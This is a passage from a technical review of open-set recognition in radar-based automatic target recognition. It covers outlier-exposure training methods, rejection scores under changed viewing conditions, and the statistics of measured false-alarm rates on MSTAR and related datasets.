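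Dhamija and colleagues noticed that networks also tend to respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. Their second loss, the Objectosphere loss, strengthens this tendency:

J_R = J_E + λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)², for a listed target

J_R = J_E + λ × ‖F‖², for a confuser

‖F‖ is the length of the feature vector, ξ is the minimum length for a target, and λ sets the weight of the added term. With ξ at 50, a T-72 image with a feature length of 40 adds 100λ to the loss, and one with a length of 60 adds nothing. A bulldozer image with a feature length of 10 also adds 100λ, so training pushes that length towards zero. After training, the system can reject images with short feature vectors, or multiply the length by the highest softmax probability and apply a threshold to the product.

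In an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, the average feature length was 95 for digits and 32 for characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. In a network trained with the Objectosphere loss, using Latin letters as confusers, the average was 77 for digits and 2 for Devanagari characters.

The table below gives the share of listed images that each network classified correctly at a Pfa of 1 per cent. For the two tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers trained the networks to reject half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 and kept the other half for testing.

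| Training method | Digits, tested against Devanagari | CIFAR-10, tested against unseen CIFAR-100 classes | CIFAR-10, tested against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confusers | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Background output | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |

The new losses greatly improved results on handwriting, where the training and test confusers were both written characters. On photographs they were little better than a background output, and the entropic loss did worse on house numbers than training without confusers. Multiplying feature length by softmax probability raised the Objectosphere results on photographs to 43.3 and 54.5 per cent.

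Dhamija and colleagues found that training the digit network to reject letters also made it robust against CIFAR photographs, but training it to reject the photographs did not make it robust against letters. Letters resemble digits, so the network has to learn finer distinctions to reject them. If the same holds for vehicles, training on a T-62 as a confuser may help a system reject cars, but training on cars may not help it reject a T-62.

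### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the few chosen confuser types with a very large and varied collection of images. For a softmax classifier, their method minimizes:

average loss on listed images + λ × average of −(1/C) × [ln p(1) + … + ln p(C)] on outliers

The second term is the entropic loss for confusers, which Hendrycks and colleagues weighted by 0.5 for images. For CIFAR-10, they took the training outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing any that were also in CIFAR, and tested on outliers from other datasets.

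The average false-rejection rate for CIFAR-10 fell from 35 to 9.5 per cent at a threshold that let through 5 per cent of unlisted images. AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.649 to 0.922 for TinyImageNet. A classifier of house numbers learned to reject letters from street signs after training on ordinary photographs from the web, whereas training on CIFAR photographs had not taught the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues to reject letters. The much greater variety of the web images may explain the difference.

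Outlier exposure did less for similar vehicles on radar. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, gathered about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from eight public sources. About 90 per cent showed ships, and none showed MSTAR vehicles. The chips served first to train a general feature extractor and then as outliers for a small classifier on top of it. In each run, the classifier learned seven randomly chosen MSTAR types, and the other three were out-of-library confusers. These are the average AUROCs with 25 labelled images per listed type:

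| Unlisted images in the test | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

Without outlier exposure, the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about real targets. Training on ships corrected this almost completely but raised the AUROC for held-out vehicles by only 0.023. With outlier exposure, increasing the number of labelled images of each listed target type from 5 to 25 raised that AUROC much more, from 0.672 to 0.840.

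The results for simulated vehicles may be too favourable. To avoid ambiguity, Inkawhich removed the simulated tanks and bulldozers, which were the types closest to the listed targets. A network trained on measured MSTAR images might also reject simulated ones partly because they look simulated.

### Adversarial outliers

Adversarial training can turn easy outliers, such as ships, into harder ones. It changes an image's pixels slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's loss, and then trains the network on the altered image. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues applied this to outlier exposure in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (2021). Their method trains the network to learn robust features of the listed targets and to favor none of those targets when given an altered outlier. For example, if an altered ship produced a high T-72 output, training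 would push that output back down.

They tested the method on SAMPLE, which pairs measured and simulated images of the same vehicles, and report that it nearly doubled detection of unlisted objects over the baseline in key settings. An AUROC above 0.5 cannot double, so this figure must refer to another measure or to a baseline no better than guessing. The method also classified listed targets more accurately than several other advanced training techniques. It did especially well when all the training images of targets were simulated, which is useful for vehicles that a developer can model on a computer but cannot image.

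The approach is still in use. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) notes that leading detection methods are largely based on outlier exposure. Its method starts with synthetic outliers and alters them during training so that their energy scores resemble those of listed objects.

### Generated unknowns

Developers without suitable outliers can use generated images instead, but the images have to be varied and realistic enough. Hendrycks and colleagues tried using training images with added noise as outliers, but the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of object. An earlier method was more successful. It trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial images, to make examples near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues still found that real, varied images worked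 better.

It takes less effort to mix existing examples, as the 2025 experiment with the ZSU-23-4 did with pairs of listed vehicles. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) mixes images of listed objects with outliers to help a network recognise unlisted objects that differ from listed ones only in details, such as a new species of bird. With three listed types, an image that is half T-72 and half ship could have a training goal of 67 per cent for the T-72 and 17 per cent for each of the others, halfway between certainty that it is a T-72 and equal probabilities for all three. The network then learns to lose confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a tank.

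Artificial outliers can also target a particular weakness. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) treats an image as a combination of features that define an object and features of its surroundings. A classifier that relies on the surroundings may accept an unfamiliar object because it appears in a familiar place. For radar, a developer could scramble the vehicle in a T-72 chip, keep the ground intact, and train the network to reject the result, so that it could no longer use the ground alone as evidence of a T-72. But the scrambled chip doesn't show another type of vehicle, so the network would not necessarily learn which differences between vehicles matter.

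### Where real outliers come from

In *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, Sisti and Bennette (2022) compared ways of obtaining outlier examples and made recommendations for overhead photographs and SAR. They note that many rejection methods need features that separate listed from unlisted objects. Such features are hard to find ready-made, but outlier examples can help a network learn them.

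Several public sources can supply confusers for a system that lists MSTAR vehicles, with different drawbacks. The clutter chips in the MSTAR release come from the same radar as the targets, but most show trees, buildings and other background. Ship images are plentiful but easy to tell from tanks. *ATRNet-STAR* has much closer confusers. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, counts 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles among the dataset's 40 civilian types. Shaya also notes that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and used 97,375 distinct images.

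If every confuser image comes from one radar and every target image from another, a network can reject the confusers by their noise or resolution without learning anything about trucks. A developer could reduce this risk by including some images of listed targets from the confusers' radar, if any exist.

A system can also collect training samples where it operates. *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021) describes one that updates itself with images collected during use. A few of these samples quickly improved its detection of unlisted objects, including in radar imagery. The samples show the local vehicles and ground as no public dataset can. However, if the system mistakes a real target for an outlier, the update trains it to reject that target.

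### The 2025 test on SAMPLE+

Flynn and colleagues combined the Objectosphere loss with simulated training images and an ensemble, a group of networks that make a joint decision. The training set contained simulated images of the ten listed targets and three in-library confusers, plus between 0 and 250 measured images in total, or at most about 19 per type on average. They tested on the remaining measured images.

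The system works as follows:

1. Train 25 networks on the same images, each starting from different random weights.
2. For a new image, find the length of the feature vector in each network and average the 25 lengths.
3. Reject the image if the average is below a threshold.
4. Otherwise, average the networks' outputs and choose the listed type with the highest result.

In a second version, a small additional network learns to combine the outputs in step 4, so it can give less weight to networks that often make confident mistakes.

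| Measured training images | System | AUROC | Accuracy on targets, without rejection | Overall accuracy, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One network | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 0 | 25 networks, averaged | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 0 | 25 networks, learned combination | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| 250 | One network | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 250 | 25 networks, averaged | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
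| 250 | 25 networks, learned combination | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

With 250 measured images, averaging 25 networks cut the share of target–confuser pairs ranked in the wrong order from 8.8 to 4.8 per cent. Networks with different random starting weights make somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Most of the benefit came from the first few networks, although AUROC was still rising slowly at 25.

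The 92 per cent accuracy on targets is a closed-set figure, because it leaves out the confusers and the rejection step. With both included, accuracy drops to 74 per cent. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of this drop to confusers that the system misidentified as one of two listed types. An operator would therefore see many false reports of those two vehicles but perhaps few of the other eight.

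They do not give a Pfa, but it can be estimated from their other figures. With an AUROC of 0.952, Pfa and the false-rejection rate must add up to no more than 31 per cent at the best threshold. The overall error rate of 26 per cent is a weighted average of the error rates on targets and confusers, so at least one of these must be 26 per cent or more. If the confusers had the higher rate, as the explanation for the drop suggests, Pfa was between about 26 and 31 per cent. This assumes that the threshold was the best one for the test images, an advantage a system in the field would not have.

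With no measured images, the ensemble did worse than the single network on all three measures. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge the drop in accuracy but write that ensembling improved AUROC for every number of measured images. Their results table shows AUROC falling from 0.823 to 0.797 in this case. The single network in the table may have been better than the average member of the ensemble. AUROC also differs by 0.016 between the two ensemble versions, even though the rejection score, as defined, does not depend on how the system combines the outputs. Differences of this size may therefore be partly due to chance.

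Averaging cannot remove an error that all 25 networks share. If the simulator makes a vehicle's hatch too bright, every network learns the wrong brightness. A few measured images correct such errors, but these images also include in-library confusers. The higher AUROC with 250 measured images may therefore come from more realistic targets, better examples of what to reject, or both.

### Whether rejecting three vehicles teaches rejection of a fourth

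Flynn and colleagues did not train the same networks without the three in-library confusers, so their results cannot be used to answer this question. By their definition, the test set also includes the unused measured images of those three types, and they report a single AUROC, 0.952, for all confusers. This figure may therefore overstate how well the system separates targets from types it was not trained on.

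There were also few such types. If the ten listed targets are SAMPLE's original ten, the public MSTAR release adds only six more, the five vehicles that SAMPLE lacks and the SLICY test object. With three of them in the library, at most three remain.

A before-and-after comparison by Zelnio and colleagues supports some transfer to new vehicles. But their out-of-library figures combine the effects of the confuser models and the score distributions, so the confuser models may account for only part of the improvement.

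Transfer to a new vehicle should depend on where it falls in the feature space. Suppose the tanks lie around 0 on some feature and the bulldozer lies at 3. Training might put a boundary at 1.5, and the system would then also reject a truck at 4. A vehicle at −3 is as far from the tanks as the bulldozer is, but training on the bulldozer doesn't require a boundary on that side. Training on three confusers can produce three such boundaries, while the networks of Flynn and colleagues have 128 features. The Objectosphere loss may help with a somewhat wider range of vehicles because it also requires strong features from targets, but an unfamiliar vehicle that produces strong features will still be accepted as a target.

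This fits the experiments with letters and ships, in which training helped most when the training confusers were at least as close to the listed classes as the test confusers. Resemblance between training and test confusers is useful when it is in the vehicles themselves. For instance, a bulldozer and a truck may both lack a turret, and a network that learned to detect turrets could reject many other vehicles without one.

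The training and test confusers may also resemble each other in ways that would not help in the field. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of MSTAR chips and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network identified the correct vehicle type 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Knowing only whether a chip came from Alabama or Florida would give about 20 per cent, so the background must also differ between vehicles at the same site. A network trained to reject the bulldozer may have learned to recognise the ground around it, and could reject the truck because it stood on similar ground.

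A rule that relies on the background would fail elsewhere. On *ATRNet-STAR*, Shaya's background-only network was 75.6 per cent accurate on new images from the scenes it had trained on, but only 6.9 per cent on other scenes. Pretraining did not solve the problem. With the vehicle hidden, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images was even more accurate on MSTAR, at 79.2 per cent.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a small experiment. They could train one network without confusers and five more, each with a different one of the five vehicles that SAMPLE lacks as its only confuser. They could then measure how much each confuser lowers the Pfa for the other four vehicles. Repeating this with the vehicles blanked out of the images would show how much of the improvement comes from the ground. If the T-62 lowered the Pfa for all four other vehicles while the truck lowered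 it only for the bulldozer, developers would know to collect confusers that closely resemble their targets.

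## Rejecting real targets whose images have changed

A system that rejects everything unfamiliar also rejects real targets. A T-72 can look unfamiliar because the radar views it from a steeper angle, a different sensor recorded it, or the crew has turned the turret or opened a hatch. The system should still identify it as a T-72, but should reject a bulldozer that looks equally unfamiliar. A score based on distance from the training images can be the same for both vehicles.

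### New objects and new conditions

The changed tank is an example of the covariate shift described earlier, since its correct name is still on the list. The bulldozer has no correct name on the list, so it is an example of semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognize as a dog. It uses the term full-spectrum detection for tests that include changed images of known objects and count them as known.

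Some researchers pursue a different goal, called failure detection, in which the system should reject any image that the classifier would misname. Suppose a classifier views a T-72 from a steep angle and calls it a BMP-2. Rejecting the image is correct under failure detection, but it is an error if the goal is to reject only unlisted vehicles, because the T-72 is on the list. An operator who mainly fears missing armoured vehicles would choose to reject only unlisted vehicles, while one who needs the exact type might choose failure detection. Both goals require the system to reject a bulldozer, which is not on the list.

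Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should respond to changed conditions. Rainey and colleagues cite Ahmed and Courville's argument that only new objects matter in practice, because classifiers should be able to handle changed conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that building such classifiers is still an active area of research, which suggests that none exist yet. Li and colleagues would rather researchers develop classifiers that handle natural changes than methods that only flag them.

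### Scores that respond more to conditions than to objects

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested the effects of new objects and changed images separately. They collected 31,807 photographs of 637 object types that are not among ImageNet's usual 1,000. These came from the same larger collection, so only the objects were new, not the style of photography. They measured how well several scores ranked objects of the usual types above the new ones, first with ordinary photographs of the usual types and then with changed images of them. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 networks.

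| Images of listed objects | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.648 | 0.593 |
| Photographs with blur, noise and other damage | 0.555 | 0.515 | 0.436 | 0.397 |
| Cartoons and other renditions | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.369 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.307 | 0.263 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, a new object looked more familiar than a sketch of a listed object in about 74 per cent of pairs. A threshold loose enough to accept most of the sketches would probably accept an even larger share of the new objects.

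The softmax score had the highest AUROC of the four on every kind of changed image, although the energy score had matched it on ordinary photographs. One likely reason is that changed conditions often weaken all of a network's outputs together, which lowers the energy score even when the output for the correct label is still clearly the highest. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the network 98 per cent confident in the correct label, but on two newer scores the image went from ranking above 99 per cent of the new objects to ranking above only about 61 per cent.

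Two radar images of a tank usually differ less than a sketch and a photograph do, so these figures do not carry over directly to SAR. But the tendency is general. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) notes that many open-set methods label everything outside the training distribution as unknown, including known objects.

### Simulated training images and measured vehicles

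Rainey and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on radar. They trained 50 networks on simulated SAMPLE images of ten vehicle types, adding heavy random noise during training. The noise raised the networks' accuracy on measured images taken at 17 degrees from 11–26 per cent to 73–92 per cent. They used those measured images to choose the amount of noise, which a developer with only simulated images could not do.

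They then studied four networks that covered the range of accuracy. For each, they set the nearest-neighbour threshold to reject 1 per cent of noisy simulated images and applied it to six sets of images. These are the results for the single nearest neighbour:

| Test images | Number | Share rejected | Share named correctly, before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New noisy simulated images | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
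| Original simulated images, without added noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured images from similar angles | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured images at about 30 degrees, two vehicle types | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects | 7,200 | 100% | No correct name on the list |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No correct name on the list |

A threshold meant to reject 1 per cent of targets rejected 16 to 32 per cent of real images of the same vehicles. The rule did even worse on the original simulated images. One network rejected 1,218 of the 1,345 images, although it had classified 1,135 of the rejected ones correctly. Another was more accurate on the images it rejected (91.7 per cent) than on those it accepted (83.2 per cent). These images lack the heavy noise of the training images, which probably affected the score.

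On measured images from similar angles, the rule was somewhat useful, since all four networks were more accurate on the images they accepted (76 to 92 per cent) than on those they rejected (52 to 78 per cent). But the most accurate network still rejected 432 images, about 336 of which it had classified correctly.

At 30 degrees, the rejection rate was not a useful guide to accuracy. The network that was right 81 per cent of the time rejected 109 of the 114 images, and the one that was right 26 per cent of the time rejected 100. The percentages are uncertain because there were so few images, of only two vehicle types, but the first network clearly rejected many correct answers.

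Rainey and colleagues also checked whether the networks that accepted more images were more accurate. Across all 50 networks, the correlation was 0.36 for measured images from similar angles, −0.13 for the new noisy images, 0.26 for the original simulated images and 0.02 for the steep measured images. Only the correlation of 0.36 was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy. They conclude that the rule is not a good proxy for whether a network can still do its task. This conclusion is about whole networks and datasets, so it does not contradict the finding that the rule gave modest information about individual measured images.

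SAMPLE is also a favourable case. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) note that its simulations copy the actual vehicles in the measured images, down to their equipment, and that its designers shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones. They repeated earlier training experiments using computer models of the vehicles from the internet, which differed from the real ones in turret position, fuel barrels and dimensions. Training with noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) had given 88 per cent accuracy on SAMPLE but gave only 21 per cent here, in a test that also covered the full range of azimuths. They measured accuracy, not rejection, but a threshold set on such simulations would probably reject more real targets than one set on SAMPLE.

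### Why photographs and noise are poor substitutes for confusers

Perfect rejection of household objects and random noise is no evidence that a system would reject trucks. A greyscale photograph of a household object has no radar shadow, speckle or bright reflections from metal corners, and a system can reject it for lacking any of these without having learned anything about the shape of vehicles. A truck imaged by the same radar as the targets has all three features, as the targets do.

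*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows how well a system can perform using such differences alone. It separated handwritten digits from other datasets with a score based on simple statistics from a network's early layers, which reflect an image's style more than its content. The score was nearly perfect and beat all earlier methods, although it was designed to detect changed conditions. The earlier methods were also nearly perfect on this test, but their performance collapsed when the researchers added changed images of the known digits.

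Pooling easy unknowns with confusers can also hide a complete failure on the confusers. Suppose a test contains 7,200 household photographs and 274 images of a bulldozer, and the system rejects every photograph but accepts every bulldozer. Its pooled Pfa is 274/7,474, or 3.7 per cent, while its Pfa for bulldozers is 100 per cent.

### Loosening the threshold

An operator who finds that the system is rejecting real tanks can loosen the threshold, but this also lets in more confusers. Suppose a nearest-neighbour rule gives these distances, where the system accepts an image if its distance is no larger than the threshold:

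- T-72s from the training angle: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3
- T-72s from a steeper angle: 3, 5, 6, 8, 10
- trucks: 4, 7, 9, 11, 12

| Threshold | Pd, training angle | Pd, steeper angle | Pfa, trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

When the test tanks are imaged from the training angle, the system has a perfect AUROC of 1. When they are imaged from the steeper angle, the AUROC is 0.72. Changing the threshold cannot improve this, because it does not change how the images are ranked. The number of false alarms also depends on how common trucks are. With ten steep-angle tanks and 100 trucks at these rates, raising the threshold from 6 to 10 recovers four more tanks and adds 40 false alarms.

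Only a better score can reduce both errors at once, such as one from a network trained on measured images. In the SAMPLE+ test described earlier, Flynn and colleagues found that without measured images in training, the scores of targets and out-of-library confusers overlapped so much that any threshold would flag many real targets as confusers. With some measured images and an ensemble of networks, the scores of the two groups were much further apart.

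### Measuring both errors under changed conditions

Few radar studies report both false alarms and false rejections after conditions change. Hill's 2024 study, cited by Flynn and colleagues, compared several detection pipelines on SAMPLE+ and fitted Gaussian mixture models to the values inside a target recognition network. The work was motivated partly by changing operating conditions and failing sensors, but the tests concerned clutter and confusers. Performance exceeded the baseline by more than ten percentage points with no clutter or confusers in the training data. The results don't show how many listed targets the same pipelines would reject at a new angle.

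Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, did measure both errors on MSTAR. They listed six vehicle types and held out four. During training, they repeatedly treated four of the six as known and the other two as unknown, so the network could practise rejection without seeing the held-out types. These are the results with the largest training sets:

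| Test condition | Listed vehicles recognized | Pfa |
|---|---|---|
| Depression angle of 15 degrees, close to training | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| Larger change of depression angle | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| Different versions of the listed vehicles | 94.6% | 0.9% |

Here the larger change of angle hardly affected the listed targets but raised Pfa twentyfold. A developer who checked only whether the system still recognized its targets would have missed the problem. The size of the increase is uncertain because the unlisted vehicles may have changed along with the angle. All five false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues give for the angle test, using training sets of different sizes, are whole multiples of 1/288. The test therefore probably had 288 images of unlisted vehicles, about as many as MSTAR has of one vehicle at one angle. If so, it included only one of the held-out vehicles, which may have been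 harder to reject than the others.

More recent work often leaves one of the error rates unclear. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) uses range profiles, which record echo strength along a single line rather than as an image, and tests them under several kinds of jamming at once. With OpenMax, the system accepted 99.75 per cent of known targets and had an AUROC of 0.905. If both figures come from the same score and test data, Pfa must have been at least 9 per cent, because a lower rate at such a high Pd would have produced a larger AUROC. The network was also trained under jamming, so the test conditions were difficult but not new to it.

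Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition*, adapted an open-set method to differences between two SAR datasets. The method rejected 80.3 per cent of unknown targets, which is a Pfa of about 20 per cent. To judge this figure, an operator also needs the share of known targets rejected at the same threshold.

A fair test would apply the same change to targets and confusers. If a score responds to viewing angle, it will seem worse at recognizing new objects than it is when only the targets appear at a new angle, and better when only the confusers do. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for photographs by matching the conditions of the known and unknown objects. A radar version could train a classifier on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on both listed and held-out vehicles at 30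 degrees, with separate Pd and Pfa for each angle.

### Using the known viewing angle

The MSTAR programme recognized the problem of changed conditions from the start. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explain that matching images against stored measurements works only for the conditions those measurements cover. The programme instead developed systems that predict how a target would look under the current conditions.

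*ATRNet-STAR* found that changes in viewing angle altered the appearance of vehicles more than changes in radar band or polarization did. Two networks performed well on a new band or polarization, but the paper found no good method for handling large changes in angle or scene.

Shaya measured how accuracy on the same dataset fell as test images moved further from the training angles, using 230 training images per vehicle type in every experiment. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

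Gaps in a library can also cause a network to misidentify targets. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images from the test angle for 30 of the 40 types. For the other ten, it had only images from an angle 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images from the test angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten to the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of the test angle with those 30. The network could not reject images, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors a rejection score would have caught.

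Shaya suggests a rule based on the angle of each image, which the system usually knows, rather than on the network's features. The system would compute the difference between that angle and the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. This would distinguish an unfamiliar angle from an unfamiliar object, which a distance score cannot do. However, the rule cannot detect changes that the sensor does not record, such as extra fuel drums or an open hatch, and the analyst would receive trucks seen from an unfamiliar angle as well as tanks.

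## How far a measured false-alarm rate can be trusted

If a system rejects all 274 MSTAR images of the D7 bulldozer taken at 15 degrees, its measured Pfa for the bulldozer is zero, but its true Pfa may be higher. A system that accepts one such image in 200 would still have about a 25 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in a test of this size.

### Many images, few vehicles

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with an upper confidence limit. After a test of n independent images with no false alarms, the 95 per cent upper limit is the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

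(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 274 images, the limit is 1.1 per cent. The simpler textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], is no use here because it is zero whenever the measured rate is zero, however few images were tested.

The limit of 1.1 per cent applies only to that bulldozer, at that site, with that radar. It is also too low, because the images are only about 1.3 degrees apart and so are not independent. Dudgeon (*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, 1998) explains that turning the view by a few degrees changes the speckle, the grainy pattern that interfering echoes produce, but hardly changes the geometry. Neighbouring images therefore show nearly the same plates and corners, and a system that mistakes one of them for a tank will probably mistake the next one too.

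Nobody knows exactly how many independent images the 274 are equivalent to. Novak and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory averaged five neighbouring views, one degree apart, into each of their stored patterns, so 72 patterns covered the full circle. If we take 72 as a rough estimate of the number of independent images, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises to 4.1 per cent.

Limits for new types of vehicle are much higher, because each type counts only once, however many images of it there are. The same formula gives the highest plausible share of types that would fool the system:

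| Confuser types tested, all rejected | 95% upper limit on the share of types that would fool the system |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AFRL reserved three confusers in the MSTAR release. Even if a system rejects all three, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of confuser types that would fool it is 63 per cent. Another thousand images of the same three would not lower this limit, because it depends on the number of types tested. The limit also assumes that the three are a random sample of everything the system might meet, but they were a bulldozer and a truck that happened to be in the collection, and a machined test object that is not a vehicle.

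The same problem affects tests that produce some false alarms. In the earlier test with seven held-out vehicles, the Pfa of 5.8 per cent came from 1,838 images, which suggests a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. But in the extreme case described earlier, where the rate is 39 per cent for the T-62 and zero for the other six types, the margin is about 14 points if the seven rates are treated as the sample.

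Dudgeon recommends reporting each estimated probability as a ratio of counts, so that readers can see how much data it is based on. For confusers, readers also need to know how many vehicle types and individual vehicles were tested.

### The share of targets

An operator looking at a declared target needs to know how likely it is to be real, and Pfa alone does not answer that. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, makes this point about ROC curves and develops an alternative curve that answers the operator's question. The answer depends on π, the share of chips that show targets:

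share of declared targets that are real = Pd × π / [Pd × π + Pfa × (1 − π)]

The ten AdaptSAPS missions specify this share. Eight of them have 40 per cent targets, the "target-rich" mission has 60 per cent and the "target-poor" mission has 30 per cent. For a system with a Pd of 0.9 and a Pfa of 0.1, the formula gives:

| Share of chips that show targets | Share of declared targets that are real |
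|---|---|
| 60% ("target-rich") | 93% |
| 40% (eight missions) | 86% |
| 30% ("target-poor") | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Even in the target-poor mission, 36 of the 120 chips (30 per cent) are targets. Targets are usually much sparser in real scenes, and Dudgeon and Lacoss observed in *The Lincoln Laboratory Journal* in 1993 that clutter dominates the imagery as a result. The prescreener removes most of the background, but the share of targets among the remaining chips depends on the area and could be far below 30 per cent.

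If one chip in 1,000 shows a target and Pd is 0.9, Pfa must be about 0.0001 for 90 per cent of declared targets to be real. Testers would need about 30,000 independent images of non-targets with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that Pfa is that low, but the whole public MSTAR release has fewer than 20,000 chips of any kind.

The overall Pfa also depends on the mix of non-targets, as in the earlier example that pooled bulldozers with household photographs. A system might accept half of all confusers but only 2 per cent of clutter. In the "baseline" mission, where 10 per cent of the chips are confusers and 50 per cent are clutter, its overall Pfa is 10 per cent. In the "confusers" mission, where each group makes up 30 per cent of the chips, the same system has an overall Pfa of 26 per cent.

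AdaptSAPS lets researchers define their own missions, with other proportions and thousands of chips. But the release has only about 4,800 confuser and clutter chips, so a mission with one target in 1,000 could include only about five targets, too few to measure Pd.

### The AdaptSAPS score

For each chip, a system in AdaptSAPS has to report the probability that it shows a target. Wise and colleagues score these probabilities with a measure called MOPA, for "measure of performance of adaptation":

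MOPA = [E + (1 − D)] / 2

D stands for discrimination and is the AUROC. E is the error in the system's stated confidence. To compute E, the software sorts the chips by reported probability and divides them into five equal bins. It compares the average reported probability in each bin with the share of chips that show targets. E is the root mean square of the five differences. A lower MOPA is better.

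Here is an invented mission with 48 targets among 120 chips:

| Bin of 24 chips | Average reported probability | Targets in the bin | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.20 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.50 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 22 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

E is 0.13. If all the chips in a bin have the same reported probability, the AUROC is 0.87, which gives a MOPA of 0.13.

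Including E improves on AUROC alone because it penalizes a system that is 80 per cent confident but right only 58 per cent of the time. But the combined score does not show which of the two quantities is responsible for a poor result. A system with an AUROC of 0.95 and an E of 0.15 has a MOPA of 0.10, and so does one with an AUROC of 0.85 and an E of 0.05. MOPA also ignores the system's final decision on each chip, so it does not measure Pfa at the threshold an operator would use.

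Chance affects E too. Even a perfectly calibrated system that reports 50 per cent for a bin of 24 chips will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Wise and colleagues recommend also reporting MOPA for each quarter of a mission, to show whether the system is adapting, but a quarter has only six chips per bin, so the typical error rises to about 20 points. They warn that E has a bias that depends on sample size and that researchers should compare scores only between samples of similar size.

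Good calibration in these missions does not carry over to missions with a smaller share of targets. If a system correctly gives an image a 90 per cent chance of showing a target when 40 per cent of chips do, the same image has only a 1.3 per cent chance when one chip in 1,000 does. A system can learn each mission's proportions from the feedback after every chip, but it would need thousands of chips to learn that only one in 1,000 shows a target.

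### Choosing the threshold on the test images

A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the test scores will get a better result than the classifier would achieve on new data. Flynn and colleagues, for instance, chose the threshold at the point on the ROC curve where Pd − Pfa is largest, and did not mention using separate data to choose it.

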